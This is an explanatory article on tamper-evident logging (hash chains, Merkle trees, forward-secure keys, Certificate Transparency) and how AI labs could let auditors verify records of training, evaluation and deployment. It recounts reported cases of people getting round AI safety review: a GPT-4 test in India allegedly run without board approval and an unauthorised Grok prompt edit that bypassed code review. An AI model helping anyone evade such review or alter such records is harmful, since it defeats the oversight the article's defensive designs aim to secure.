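# Tamper-evident audit logs that outside auditors can check at AI labs

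## What would outsiders need an AI lab's records to show?

A tamper-evident audit log is a record of events designed so that anyone holding a small fingerprint of an earlier version can detect, though not prevent, later changes or deletions. It is useful when the keeper of a record may have a reason to rewrite it. Web browsers already rely on a large public example, Certificate Transparency, to help catch website certificates that nobody should have issued. An AI lab, meaning a company that trains large AI models, could keep its records of training, testing and release in the same way, so auditors or regulators would not have to take the lab's word that nobody had edited them.

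How useful tamper-evident records would be depends on what they contain and what the outsiders want to learn. Outsiders usually want to know whether every model that people used went through the review the lab had promised, which is a broader question than whether a file has changed.

### One model's path through a lab

A model's history begins with a training run, a computing job that creates or changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves). During the run, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, partly so they can recover from a hardware failure. The last checkpoint of the first big run is seldom the final product. Engineers pick a checkpoint and start further runs from it, using fine-tuning, which trains the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. These runs produce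 their own checkpoints, so the history has many branches, many of them abandoned.

While this work is going on, staff, and sometimes outside specialists, test the model for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and test how well its safeguards hold. Each test covers one checkpoint in one configuration, with a particular set of filters and a particular system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message). If the lab then trains the model further, the results describe an earlier version than the one it will release, so a reviewer who reads "the model passed" needs to know which checkpoint passed.

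Then somebody has to approve it, perhaps an executive, a safety committee or a joint body with a business partner. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft set up a joint body called the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in a paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. The board's procedures date from 2021. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one is due for review before its first release or its deployment in a partner's product. Staff document for the board how they identified, measured and managed the risks. Microsoft then runs its own safety review of the model inside the finished product. With two companies and two review points, this arrangement presumably produces more than one set of records.

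People may use a model long before the public hears of it. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, for instance to write code or run experiments. A model that is never released to the public can still do a great deal of work there. A limited trial with real customers falls between internal deployment and public release, and it may be unclear which rules apply. After public release, the lab can still swap in a new checkpoint, rewrite the system prompt or loosen a filter at any time without telling its users.

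Outsiders can struggle to tell even which model a product is running. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft disclosed that the preview of its Bing chatbot had been using an early version for five weeks. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing’s AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI’s new GPT-4*, people had largely assumed this, but nobody had confirmed it.

### Who would check, and why ordinary logs are weak evidence

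An auditor hired by the lab would compare its records with its published safety policy. Outside evaluators need to know that the checkpoint they tested is the one the lab released. A regulator would look for models that crossed a legal threshold without the required notice, and accident investigators have to reconstruct who changed what, and in what order. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes combining testing by the developer, assessment by qualified third parties and government testing, with the government testing mandatory before release for the most advanced models. Outside reviewers in such a system would still rely on the lab's own records for anything they did not witness. A company's directors need these records too, because they typically have no account on the training cluster and rely on what managers tell them.

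Most computer systems already keep logs, in text files or database tables, of who signed in, which jobs ran and what software went live. But administrators control the machines that store these logs, and a careful administrator can delete a line or change a date without leaving a trace. Records can also disappear without bad intent, since many systems automatically delete old logs to save space. An auditor who receives a clean log six months later can't tell whether nothing went wrong or someone removed the evidence. This also hurts honest labs, because they can't prove that nobody altered their logs.

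### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft has confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, before OpenAI had announced the model. Journalists have claimed that it did so before the Deployment Safety Board had cleared the model.

Two investigations support it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. An independent director of OpenAI reportedly learned of the test from an employee, after a directors' meeting that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had attended without mentioning it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Journal's reporter Keach Hagey, matches this account, but both probably rely on the same reporting. The other investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew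 Marantz, appeared in The New Yorker in April 2026 and drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), it found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. It identified the director as Tasha McCauley and quoted a researcher, Jacob Hilton, who said the episode had been "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leadership did not know of the test at the time, which seems to conflict with OpenAI having advised against it, though perhaps different people knew different things.

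In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, said some colleagues thought Bing had received a new version of GPT-4 that nobody had tested properly. A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, told The New York Times that GPT-4 had played no part in the India tests, but the company later reversed itself. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recorded both the complaint and the denial.

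The episode came up again in court in the spring of 2026, when a jury in Oakland heard Elon Musk's suit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. The sworn evidence was more about how OpenAI treated safety review in general than about the India test. In her recorded deposition, McCauley spoke of "real doubts" about whether the directors could trust what Altman told them, but The Mendocino Voice (2026) quotes nothing from her about the test. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Her testimony resembles the Journal's earlier reporting about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, in which OpenAI's lead counsel disputed that the lawyers had given such advice.

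The India test came up when Musk's lawyer questioned David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance. Business Insider reported that the lawyer asked about complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without first going through safety review. Schizer answered that a chief executive who withholds such information is "a big problem". But he was asked to assume the lawyer's facts and give an opinion on them, so his answer is not evidence that the test skipped review. The verdict did not settle the matter either, because the jurors found that Musk had sued too late, as The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) reported.

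A good log would have recorded the deployment, including its date, the exact model version and the fact that users in India were receiving it. It would also have recorded each decision of the Deployment Safety Board. Anyone comparing these entries would have seen that the board had not approved the deployment beforehand. McCauley would not have relied on a chance conversation, and others could easily have checked a spokesman's denial.

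But the test ran on Microsoft's search engine, so a log of OpenAI's own actions might have contained nothing about it. To be useful here, the log would have to cover every company that holds a copy of the weights. Even then, it would not have stopped the test, since a log helps only if someone with the power to act reads it. If the reporting is right, Microsoft went ahead against advice, and some of the people who found out did little about it.

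### The Grok prompt change of 14 May 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. In an explanation reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's code review, in which a second person checks an edit before it goes live.

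A change to the instructions altered what a widely used product told the public, and it did not require any change to the model's weights. A log that covered only training runs and model releases would have had no entry for the new instructions.

xAI said that it had investigated thoroughly, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that it had reversed the change. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It did not say who made the change, what exactly the new text was or how it got past review. Users' screenshots are independent evidence of what Grok wrote. For everything else, including the claim that a review process existed and that someone evaded it, the public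 has only xAI's word. (Grok's own replies blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's guess about its maker's staff is not evidence.) Even the time is slightly uncertain: xAI gave it in Pacific Standard Time, which California does not use in May, so the real moment could be an hour off.

With a good log, an auditor could have seen the prompt before and after the edit, when the edit was made, which user account made it, and that it had skipped review. xAI probably had a log like this, since it could date the change to within minutes. But outsiders could not confirm that the company's version of events matched a record made that night, or that this was the only such edit.

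The log would not have kept the new prompt from reaching users. To block it, xAI would have needed a serving system that loads only prompts with an approval attached. An account name in a log entry also doesn't establish who was using the account, because people share and steal passwords. When xAI publishes a prompt on GitHub, readers can't tell from that alone whether Grok receives the same text.

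### Integrity, completeness and truthfulness

Someone checking a lab's records might doubt their integrity, completeness or truthfulness, which are easily confused. Integrity means that the entries haven't changed since they were logged. Completeness means that every relevant event has an entry. Truthfulness means that the entries are correct. A log can have any one of these properties without the others.

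The published accounts don't allege that anyone altered a record in either case. OpenAI's directors had incomplete information, because nothing they received mentioned a deployment that had taken place. Some of what they were told also seems to have been false. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Even a flawless tamper-evident log would preserve a false entry exactly as someone typed it.

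Integrity is the property that cryptography secures most directly, but it is also the one these two cases put least in doubt, which somewhat weakens the case for tamper-evident logs. Integrity still matters because the other two checks are worth little without it. In an ordinary log, an insider could fill the gap where the India approval should have been by adding an approval dated 2022 once the questions started, and an auditor searching for gaps would find none. Similarly, comparing an entry with outside evidence is of little use if its author can revise the entry to fit. A tamper-evident log forces people to commit to their entries before they know what an investigator will look for. They can still lie, but they have to do it in advance and consistently, often under their own names.

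Completeness looks like the hardest of the three to show, because a log's fingerprint can't reveal an event that nobody entered. Evidence of a missing entry has to come from outside the log, such as from a second company's records, a count of the chips in use, or users who notice that a chatbot has started behaving strangely.

### Hashes and digital signatures

The fingerprints mentioned so far are hashes, also called digests. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file, from a single word to a checkpoint of many hundreds of gigabytes, into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same input always gives the same hash, and even the slightest change to the input gives an unrelated one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

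There are more possible files than possible hashes, so some files must share a hash. The method is secure as long as nobody can find two such files. With a sound 256-bit function, finding them would take about 2^128 attempts, far beyond any computer. An evaluator who keeps the 64-character hash of the checkpoint she tested can therefore check later whether the lab released that checkpoint, without storing the weights herself. She or someone she trusts must be able to compute the hash of the released weights.

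Working backwards from a hash to an unknown file is also infeasible, so a lab can hand over hashes of confidential documents without revealing their contents. This protection fails when the contents are easy to guess. If a document contains only "approved" or "rejected", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the document before hashing it and disclose that number only to people entitled to check.

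A digital signature shows who signed a document, which a hash alone can't do. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may have. Software combines the private key with the document's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the document, the signature and the public key can then check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the document has changed or if a different key made the signature. If the Deployment Safety Board had signed each approval together with the hash of the version it covered, a director could have counted the signatures to see whether there were three approvals or one. Anyone who claimed that the lawyers had waived review would have had to produce the lawyers' signature.

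A signature shows that someone with access to the key signed those exact bytes, though that person could be a thief rather than the key's owner. It doesn't show that the review was careful or that the date in the document is right.

Hashes and signatures don't make a log tamper-evident if only the lab holds them. An administrator who edits an entry can compute a new hash and store it over the old one, and a lab that signs its own log can sign a revised version just as validly. The log becomes tamper-evident once someone outside the lab holds an earlier hash that the lab cannot change. Sending outsiders a separate hash for each of millions of entries would be clumsy, and separate hashes would not by themselves establish the order of events. Hash chains and Merkle trees solve both problems by tying all the entries to a single value.

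## How do hash chains and Merkle trees reveal a changed record?

In a hash chain, the hash stored with each entry depends on that entry and on the hash before it, so the last hash depends on the whole log. Software builds the chain one entry at a time with the formula

h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i-1))

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and h_i is the hash stored with entry number i. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value, h0, which can simply be a row of zeros. Suppose an AI lab logs four events in the life of one model:

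| Entry | Event | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training run approved | h1 = H(entry 1, h0) |
| 2 | Training run started | h2 = H(entry 2, h1) |
| 3 | Safety evaluation failed | h3 = H(entry 3, h2) |
| 4 | Model deployed | h4 = H(entry 4, h3) |

To check the file, an auditor starts from h0, recalculates the four hashes in order and compares each one with the stored value.

Suppose an administrator changes "failed" to "passed" in entry 3 and touches nothing else. The auditor's first two hashes match the stored ones, but the check fails at entry 3 because the new text produces a different hash. A more careful administrator would also replace the stored h3 with the hash of the new text. Entry 3 then passes, but entry 4 fails because the stored h4 was computed using the old h3. Deleting entry 2, inserting an extra entry or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

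### Why a chain needs an outsider

The administrator can also recompute h4, and then every hash in the file matches and the auditor finds nothing wrong. Anyone who can write to the whole file can do this, and for a log of a million short entries it takes an ordinary computer seconds.

Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If the administrator deletes entry 4, the remaining three entries still form a valid chain, so the administrator doesn't have to recompute any hashes. Nothing in the file shows that a fourth entry existed. This is a serious weakness for an AI lab, because the latest entries are often the ones under dispute, such as the record of a deployment that followed a failed evaluation.

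Both tricks fail if someone outside the lab already holds the original h4. The rewritten log ends in a different hash, and to make a false entry 3 lead to the original h4, the administrator would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible. The shortened log ends in h3, and the administrator can only get from h3 to h4 by restoring the deleted entry. The outsider needs to store only 32 bytes, however long the log is.

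The outsider's hash covers only the entries that existed when the lab handed it over. Someone who holds h2 can detect changes to entries 1 and 2, but the lab can still rewrite entries 3 and 4 undetected. If the lab sends its latest hash to an auditor every night, an insider has up to a day to alter a new entry without being detected. A hash from the end of 2022 would have exposed any later attempt to backdate an approval of Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India.

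The outsider also has to check the log against the hash. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) treat auditing as essential to tamper evidence, because a keeper who knows that nobody will ever check a particular hash can alter the entries it covers. They therefore want whoever submits an entry to pass the resulting hash to auditors immediately, so that the submitter and the keeper can't later agree to change the entry. Auditors also need to compare hashes with one another, because a dishonest keeper could show different versions of the log to different people (a split view).

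### Keys that change after every entry

A machine can't always contact an outsider after each entry. In the late 1990s, cryptographers worked out how to protect the entries written between contacts, using secret keys that the machine keeps replacing. This is called forward-secure logging. Schneier and Kelsey describe one design in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* and, in journal form, in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). One of their examples is an electronic wallet, such as a smart card, that communicates with a bank's computers only occasionally.

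The design uses message authentication codes, or tags. A tag is a short value that software computes from data and a secret key. It resembles a digital signature, except that the same key makes and checks it. An auditor who can check a tag could therefore also have forged it, which makes tags poor evidence for a third party.

Before the first entry, the logging machine and a trusted computer elsewhere agree on a secret key, A1. When entry 1 arrives, the machine adds it to a hash chain and uses A1 to compute a tag for the new chain hash. It then hashes A1 to produce the next key, A2, and overwrites A1 so that no copy remains on the machine. Entry 2 gets a tag made with A2, and the process repeats.

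An intruder who takes over the machine after entry 4 finds only A5. To change entry 3 without detection, the intruder would need A3 to make a new tag, and nobody can recover A3 from A5 by running the hash function backwards. The trusted computer still has A1, so it can derive all the keys in turn and check each tag.

Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt every entry with a key derived from that entry's tag key, so an intruder can't read the old entries either. The trusted computer can give a less trusted reviewer the decryption keys for chosen entries. The reviewer can then read those entries but can't alter them without being detected. A similar scheme might suit an AI lab that wants to show an auditor its deployment records but not its training methods.

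*Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001; first version 1998) gave the idea a firmer mathematical basis. It defines what it means for a scheme to stay secure after someone steals its current key, builds schemes that provably meet the definition, and applies them to access logs on machines that attackers break into.

Forward security protects only entries made before the break-in. An intruder who has A5 can compute A6, A7 and all the later keys, just as the machine would, and use them to log anything. The intruder can still delete the old entries. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it takes hardware that can't erase what it has written, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Their scheme only ensures that the trusted computer will notice the loss the next time it is in contact with the machine.

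Detecting a shortened log takes extra care even with changing keys. If each entry's tag is stored next to it in the file, an intruder can delete the last two entries of a four-entry log, and the tags on the first two will still be correct. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the intruder can't then validly continue or close the log, because writing a new entry 3 or a closing record would require the key A3, which the machine has erased.

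*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a logging system that deals with truncation differently. Nitro combines the tags of all the entries so far into one running tag, which it keeps in memory. To pass off the first two entries as the whole log, an intruder would have to remove the contributions of entries 3 and 4 from the running tag, and calculating those contributions requires keys that no longer exist. Nitro also saves the running tag to disk from time to time, but encrypts it first so the intruder can't simply restore an old value. If the final check fails, the last saved tag that still matches shows the auditor how much of the log is intact. In the paper's tests, which ran two known attacks 20 times each, Nitro detected the alteration every time and correctly identified the unaltered entries.

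How much forward-secure logging helps at an AI lab depends on whom the outsiders distrust. It depends on the machine having recorded the early entries faithfully and erased the old keys. That is reasonable to assume if the worry is a hacker, or an employee who gains administrative rights halfway through a project, but not if it is the lab's management, who could have kept a copy of A1 from the start and used it to rewrite everything. Crosby and Wallach assume instead that the log's keeper may be dishonest from the first day, which is closer to a regulator's position. A lab with a working network connection could also send its latest hash to an outsider every few minutes, in which case changing keys would add little protection.

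### Merkle trees

Hash chains are slow to check. To confirm that entry 3 is in a log of a million entries, an auditor who holds only the latest hash must recompute the hash for each of the 999,997 entries that follow. A Merkle tree also ties every entry to a single hash, but it lets the auditor skip almost all of those calculations.

The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains. If anyone changes an entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash on the path from that entry up to and including the root.

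Certificate Transparency, the public log system for website certificates, uses trees of this type. Its current specification, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, has experimental status at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes the internet's technical standards. It gives one formula for the hash of an entry (a leaf of the tree) and another for the hash of a pair (a node):

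```
leaf = HASH(0x00 || entry)
node = HASH(0x01 || left || right)
```

The sign || means "joined to", and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1. These bytes distinguish leaf hashes from node hashes. Without them, someone could join two leaf hashes into a 64-byte string and present that string as an entry. Its hash would equal the hash of the node above the two leaves, so the log would appear to contain an entry that nobody had made.

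Most logs don't have a number of entries that is a power of two, such as four or eight, so the specification also fixes the tree's shape. The software splits the list at the largest power of two smaller than its length, then splits each part by the same rule. For example, seven entries divide into four and three, and the three divide into two and one.

Suppose the lab's log now has three more entries: a changed system prompt (entry 5), a new fine-tuning run (entry 6) and a passed evaluation (entry 7). The tree looks like this:

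```
                    R7
              /            \
         N1234              N567
        /     \            /    \
     N12       N34      N56      L7
     /  \      /  \     /  \
   L1   L2   L3   L4  L5   L6
```

L1 to L7 are the leaf hashes of the seven entries. The digits in a node's name list the entries below it, so N34 is the hash of L3 joined to L4. R7 is the root when the log has seven entries. The lab signs a tree head, a statement of the log's size and root at that moment, and sends it to the auditor.

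### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose the lab shows the auditor entry 4, "model deployed", and the auditor wants to confirm that it is in the log. The lab sends an inclusion proof, which here consists of three hashes: L3, N12 and N567. The auditor hashes the entry and works upwards:

```
L4    = HASH(0x00 || entry 4)
N34   = HASH(0x01 || L3 || L4)
N1234 = HASH(0x01 || N12 || N34)
R7    = HASH(0x01 || N1234 || N567)
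```

The entry's position and the size of the log determine which hash goes on the left at each step. If the last result equals the root in the signed tree head, entry 4 is in the log in fourth place with exactly that wording. If the lab had shown the auditor a different version of the entry, L4 and every hash calculated from it would have been different.

The auditor never sees the other six entries, which matters to a lab with trade secrets. But L3 is the hash of a single entry, so an auditor could guess that entry's wording, hash the guess and compare the result with L3. To prevent this, the lab must add a long random number to any guessable entry before hashing it.

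### Proving that nobody rewrote the past

An inclusion proof covers only one version of the log. A dishonest lab could sign a new tree every day, each valid on its own but with a different history. Crosby and Wallach observed that earlier tree designs mostly assumed a trustworthy author and so did not need to compare versions.

Their solution, the history tree, is a Merkle tree from which the keeper can recover any earlier root. As the log grows, parts of the tree fill up and stop changing. N12, for example, is fixed once entries 1 and 2 are both present. Crosby and Wallach call such a node frozen. To recreate the root from an earlier date, the software ignores later entries and combines the nodes that were frozen by then. Certificate Transparency uses essentially the same tree but handles incomplete trees slightly differently.

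Suppose the auditor received a tree head when the log had three entries, just after the failed evaluation. The log now has seven entries, and the auditor wants to know whether the first three are still the same. The lab sends a consistency proof, consisting of L3, L4, N12 and N567. From these four hashes the auditor calculates both the old root and the new one:

```
Old root:  R3    = HASH(0x01 || N12 || L3)

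New root:  N34   = HASH(0x01 || L3 || L4)
           N1234 = HASH(0x01 || N12 || N34)
           R7    = HASH(0x01 || N1234 || N567)
```

If both results match the signed tree heads, the new log begins with the same three entries as the old one. The proof works because both calculations use L3 and N12. Suppose the lab had changed entry 3 to "evaluation passed" before building the seven-entry tree. The original L3 would give the correct old root but the wrong new one, and the altered L3 would do the reverse. No single L3 would give both correct roots unless the lab could find two different inputs with the same hash.

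This example comes from Laurie and colleagues' specification, with different labels. The specification also includes proofs from other starting points. An auditor whose last tree head covered four entries needs only one hash, N567, because the old root was N1234. An auditor starting from six entries needs three hashes. After a successful check, the auditor can throw away the old tree head, since the new one covers everything the old one did.

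This check covers entries 1 and 2 even though the auditor never looks at them. N12 fixes their contents, so a lab that had altered either one couldn't show that the original N12 leads to the new root. Crosby and Wallach point out that auditors can therefore divide the work, each inspecting only the entries that concern it. For instance, an outside evaluator could check the entries about its own tests and leave the deployment records to a regulator.

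### How large the proofs are

An inclusion proof needs about one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A log of a million entries has 20 levels, so the proof is at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A consistency proof can need one more hash. With a hash chain, the auditor needs a hash for every later entry, which is half the log on average for an entry picked at random.

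| Entries in the log | Inclusion proof in a Merkle tree | Average data for the same check in a hash chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 hashes, 320 bytes | 16 kilobytes |
| 1 million | 20 hashes, 640 bytes | 16 megabytes |
| 1 billion | 30 hashes, 960 bytes | 16 gigabytes |

Crosby and Wallach found a similar gap with a working prototype. In a log of 80 million events, it needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was present, while they calculated that a hash chain would need 800 megabytes. Their proofs are larger than the table suggests, partly because each hash came with 20 bytes of extra data for searching.

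A hash chain can include shortcuts that let an auditor skip thousands of entries at once. Crosby and Wallach examined an earlier design of this kind and concluded that a dishonest log keeper could make the shortcuts disagree with the chain. A new auditor would therefore have to read the whole log once before relying on them. A Merkle tree avoids this problem because it has only one path from each entry to the root.

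The saving may not matter much for one AI lab with one auditor. Sixteen megabytes is a small download, and an auditor who intends to read every entry loses nothing by replaying a chain. Merkle trees are more useful when many outsiders each want to check a few entries, or when the log also records small events such as every job on a training cluster.

### Deleting old entries openly

Keeping every entry forever is expensive, and privacy law may require a company to erase some. Crosby and Wallach extended the history tree so that the keeper can delete old entries and prove that the rules allowed each deletion.

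Whoever submits an entry can mark it, for example as "must keep". A node carries the mark if either of the two items below it does, and the marks feed into the hashes, so removing a mark later would change the root. When the keeper deletes a branch with no marks, it keeps only the top node's hash and the record that the node was unmarked. If an auditor later asks for one of the deleted entries, the keeper shows that it belonged to an unmarked branch. In a test on four million events, deleting everything except the events from one computer removed 98% of the events and 95% of the tree.

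An auditor can use the same marks to request all the entries of one type. If a lab marked each deployment, it could give the auditor a list of deployments and a proof that the list included every marked entry in the log. The proof would not reveal a deployment that someone had logged without the mark or not logged at all.

After an open deletion, the keeper can no longer produce consistency proofs for tree heads that date from the deleted stretch of entries, so auditors have to finish those checks beforehand. The formulas in the Certificate Transparency specification don't include marks, so a lab that wanted open deletion would have to change that design.

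### How fast such logs run

Crosby and Wallach tested their prototype on records from 13 servers in their university department. The servers produced about ten events a second, and the prototype could log 1,750 a second on one core of an ordinary 2009 processor. Digital signatures took up 83% of the processing time. Moving the signing to other processors raised the rate to 10,500 a second. Crosby and Wallach estimated that one processor could reach about 17,000 by signing only every sixteenth root, which is safe because each root also covers all the earlier entries.

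The tree added 13.6 gigabytes to the 14 gigabytes of logs, roughly doubling the storage. The prototype produced 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent events, which were still in the computer's memory, but only 32 a second for events spread over the whole log, because it had to wait for the hard disk.

Even the 2009 prototype was fast enough to log a lab's main decisions. If a lab recorded a thousand approvals, training runs, evaluations and prompt changes a day, the prototype could log them all in less than one second.

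Speed becomes a problem when a log covers everything a computer does. Nitro records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. A busy server makes enormous numbers of them. Zhao and colleagues compared Nitro with QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, on 36-core virtual machines. They measured the processor time each system added, so their results are not directly comparable with Crosby and Wallach's, which are in events per second. QuickLog2 increased the tested programs' processor time by 16% to 895%. Nitro did 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better on more typical work, such as web browsing.

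A logger drops entries when events arrive faster than it can process them. In seven stress tests, QuickLog2 lost 31% of its entries in the mildest test and 90% to 98% in the others, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%. Zhao and colleagues also added their own tags to eAudit, a fast logger with no protection against tampering. eAudit alone lost at most 5% of its entries in any test, but with the tags it lost 10% to 52%. Nitro avoided such heavy losses mainly because its designers built the logging and the cryptography together, so each processor core could tag its own entries.

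If the logger drops an entry before tagging it, the tags hold no trace of it, so the remaining entries still pass every check. An intruder could exploit this by flooding a machine with harmless activity and doing the real damage while the logger is overloaded. If the logger drops an entry after tagging it, the check fails even though nobody has tampered with anything.

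## How does Certificate Transparency let outsiders check a log's operator?

Certificate Transparency has let outsiders check logs across the web for more than a decade. It divides the work among the organisations that issue certificates, the operators that keep logs of them, and the people who check both.

### Certificate authorities and the DigiNotar breach

When a browser opens an encrypted connection, the website sends it a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a domain name. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the certificate, and should first check that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers and operating systems carry lists of authorities they trust. Any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any domain, so a company's visitors are exposed to mistakes by authorities the company has never dealt with.

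DigiNotar was a Dutch authority on those lists. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs how an intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a certificate covering Google's subdomains, which somebody used for weeks to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. That certificate came to light on 28 August, when its contents appeared online.

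The investigators identified 531 false certificates but couldn't say whether there were more. DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had deleted or altered records, so a lack of suspicious entries didn't rule out other false certificates. Since nobody could list everything DigiNotar's systems had signed, it wasn't safe to rely on any of it, and the company went bankrupt, according to *Operation Black Tulip* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

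A hash chain with its latest hash stored elsewhere would have exposed the deletions, but not a certificate that the intruder issued without logging it. Certificate Transparency addresses this by putting the log outside the issuer's control and having browsers reject unlogged certificates. The DigiNotar breach prompted its introduction, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs some of the logs.

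### From submission to browser

The steps below follow the specification by Laurie and colleagues. Today's logs follow either an earlier version of it or a newer design called static-ct-api, but the roles are the same.

Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a log a signed draft, called a precertificate, along with the certificates that link it to a root authority the log accepts. This keeps junk out of the log and ties each entry to an authority that can't later disown it. The specification treats a wrongly issued precertificate as equivalent to a wrongly issued certificate, even if the authority never issues the final certificate.

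The log's operator checks the submission and returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry to the log within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay. The authority usually puts the timestamp inside the finished certificate, which then goes to the website. A promise is quicker than an inclusion proof because the operator can answer immediately and add a batch of entries before signing a new root. However, a false certificate can work in browsers before any monitor can see it. Laurie and colleagues set no upper limit on the delay. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* allows at most one minute for logs of the newer design.

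Before the delay runs out, the operator must add the entry, recalculate the root and sign a new tree head.

When someone visits the website, the browser checks the signatures on the timestamps. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs if a certificate lasts up to 180 days and from three if it lasts longer. At least two separate organisations must run those logs. So to get an unlogged certificate past Chrome, a dishonest authority would need two operators to break their promises.

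At this point, the browser has seen only promises. Auditors check that operators keep them. In Certificate Transparency, an auditor is anyone who checks an operator's conduct. An auditor takes a timestamp from a certificate, waits until the merge delay has passed and asks the log for an inclusion proof. If the operator can't supply one, the auditor has a promise that the operator signed and broke. A browser could do this check itself, but asking the log would reveal to its operator which site the user had visited. Laurie and colleagues therefore prefer that the website send the proof with its certificate.

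Monitors look at what the entries say. A monitor repeats the same routine for every log it watches:

1. It fetches the latest tree head and checks the signature.
2. It downloads all the entries added since last time.
3. It searches them for certificates of interest, such as any for its own domains.
4. It confirms that the entries it downloaded produce the root in the tree head, either by rebuilding the whole tree or by using a consistency proof.

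A monitor that finds a certificate nobody ordered can ask the authority to revoke it, or ask browser makers to stop trusting the authority.

### Why authorities log their certificates

A certificate authority gains little from publishing its own mistakes, and a dishonest one would prefer to hide them. But browsers reject unlogged certificates, which gives issuers and website owners a strong motive to submit them, as Laurie and colleagues expected. Chrome doesn't class failure to meet its timestamp rule as misconduct by the authority, but it rejects the certificate, so visitors get a warning when they try to open the customer's website.

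Authorities sometimes break this rule by accident. agwa.name's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* reports that, in one week, its author found 16 authorities issuing certificates that some or all of the main browsers rejected. The authorities had mishandled a routine move to new logs, and visitors saw an error such as "This Connection Is Not Private".

This pressure exists only where software enforces the rule. Chrome stops enforcing it if a copy of the browser has gone 70 days without a fresh list of approved logs. Most programs other than browsers never enforced it, which mattered in the Fina case.

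### Split views, gossip and witnesses

An operator can pass every check described so far and still deceive people by keeping two versions of the log. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries, and auditors A and B both hold its tree head. The operator is helping someone who has a false certificate for google.com. It shows auditor A, who has come across the certificate in use, a version with that certificate as entry 1,001, and shows auditor B, who works for Google, a version with a harmless entry in its place.

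An operator can show two auditors different versions of a log and still pass each auditor's checks. Auditor A asks for an inclusion proof and gets a valid one. Auditor B reads every entry and finds nothing wrong. Both also get valid proofs that the first 1,000 entries, which the two versions share, are unchanged. The auditors can detect the deception by comparing their tree heads, which have the same size and carry the operator's signature but have different roots. The operator can also never merge the two versions, because no consistency proof can link one to the other.

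Laurie and colleagues' specification doesn't cover this attack, so they say that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. One remedy is gossip, in which people who receive tree heads share them with one another. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues noted in *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) that hardly anyone had deployed it. The existing proposals required changes to the internet's infrastructure, communication among many parties, or a blockchain.

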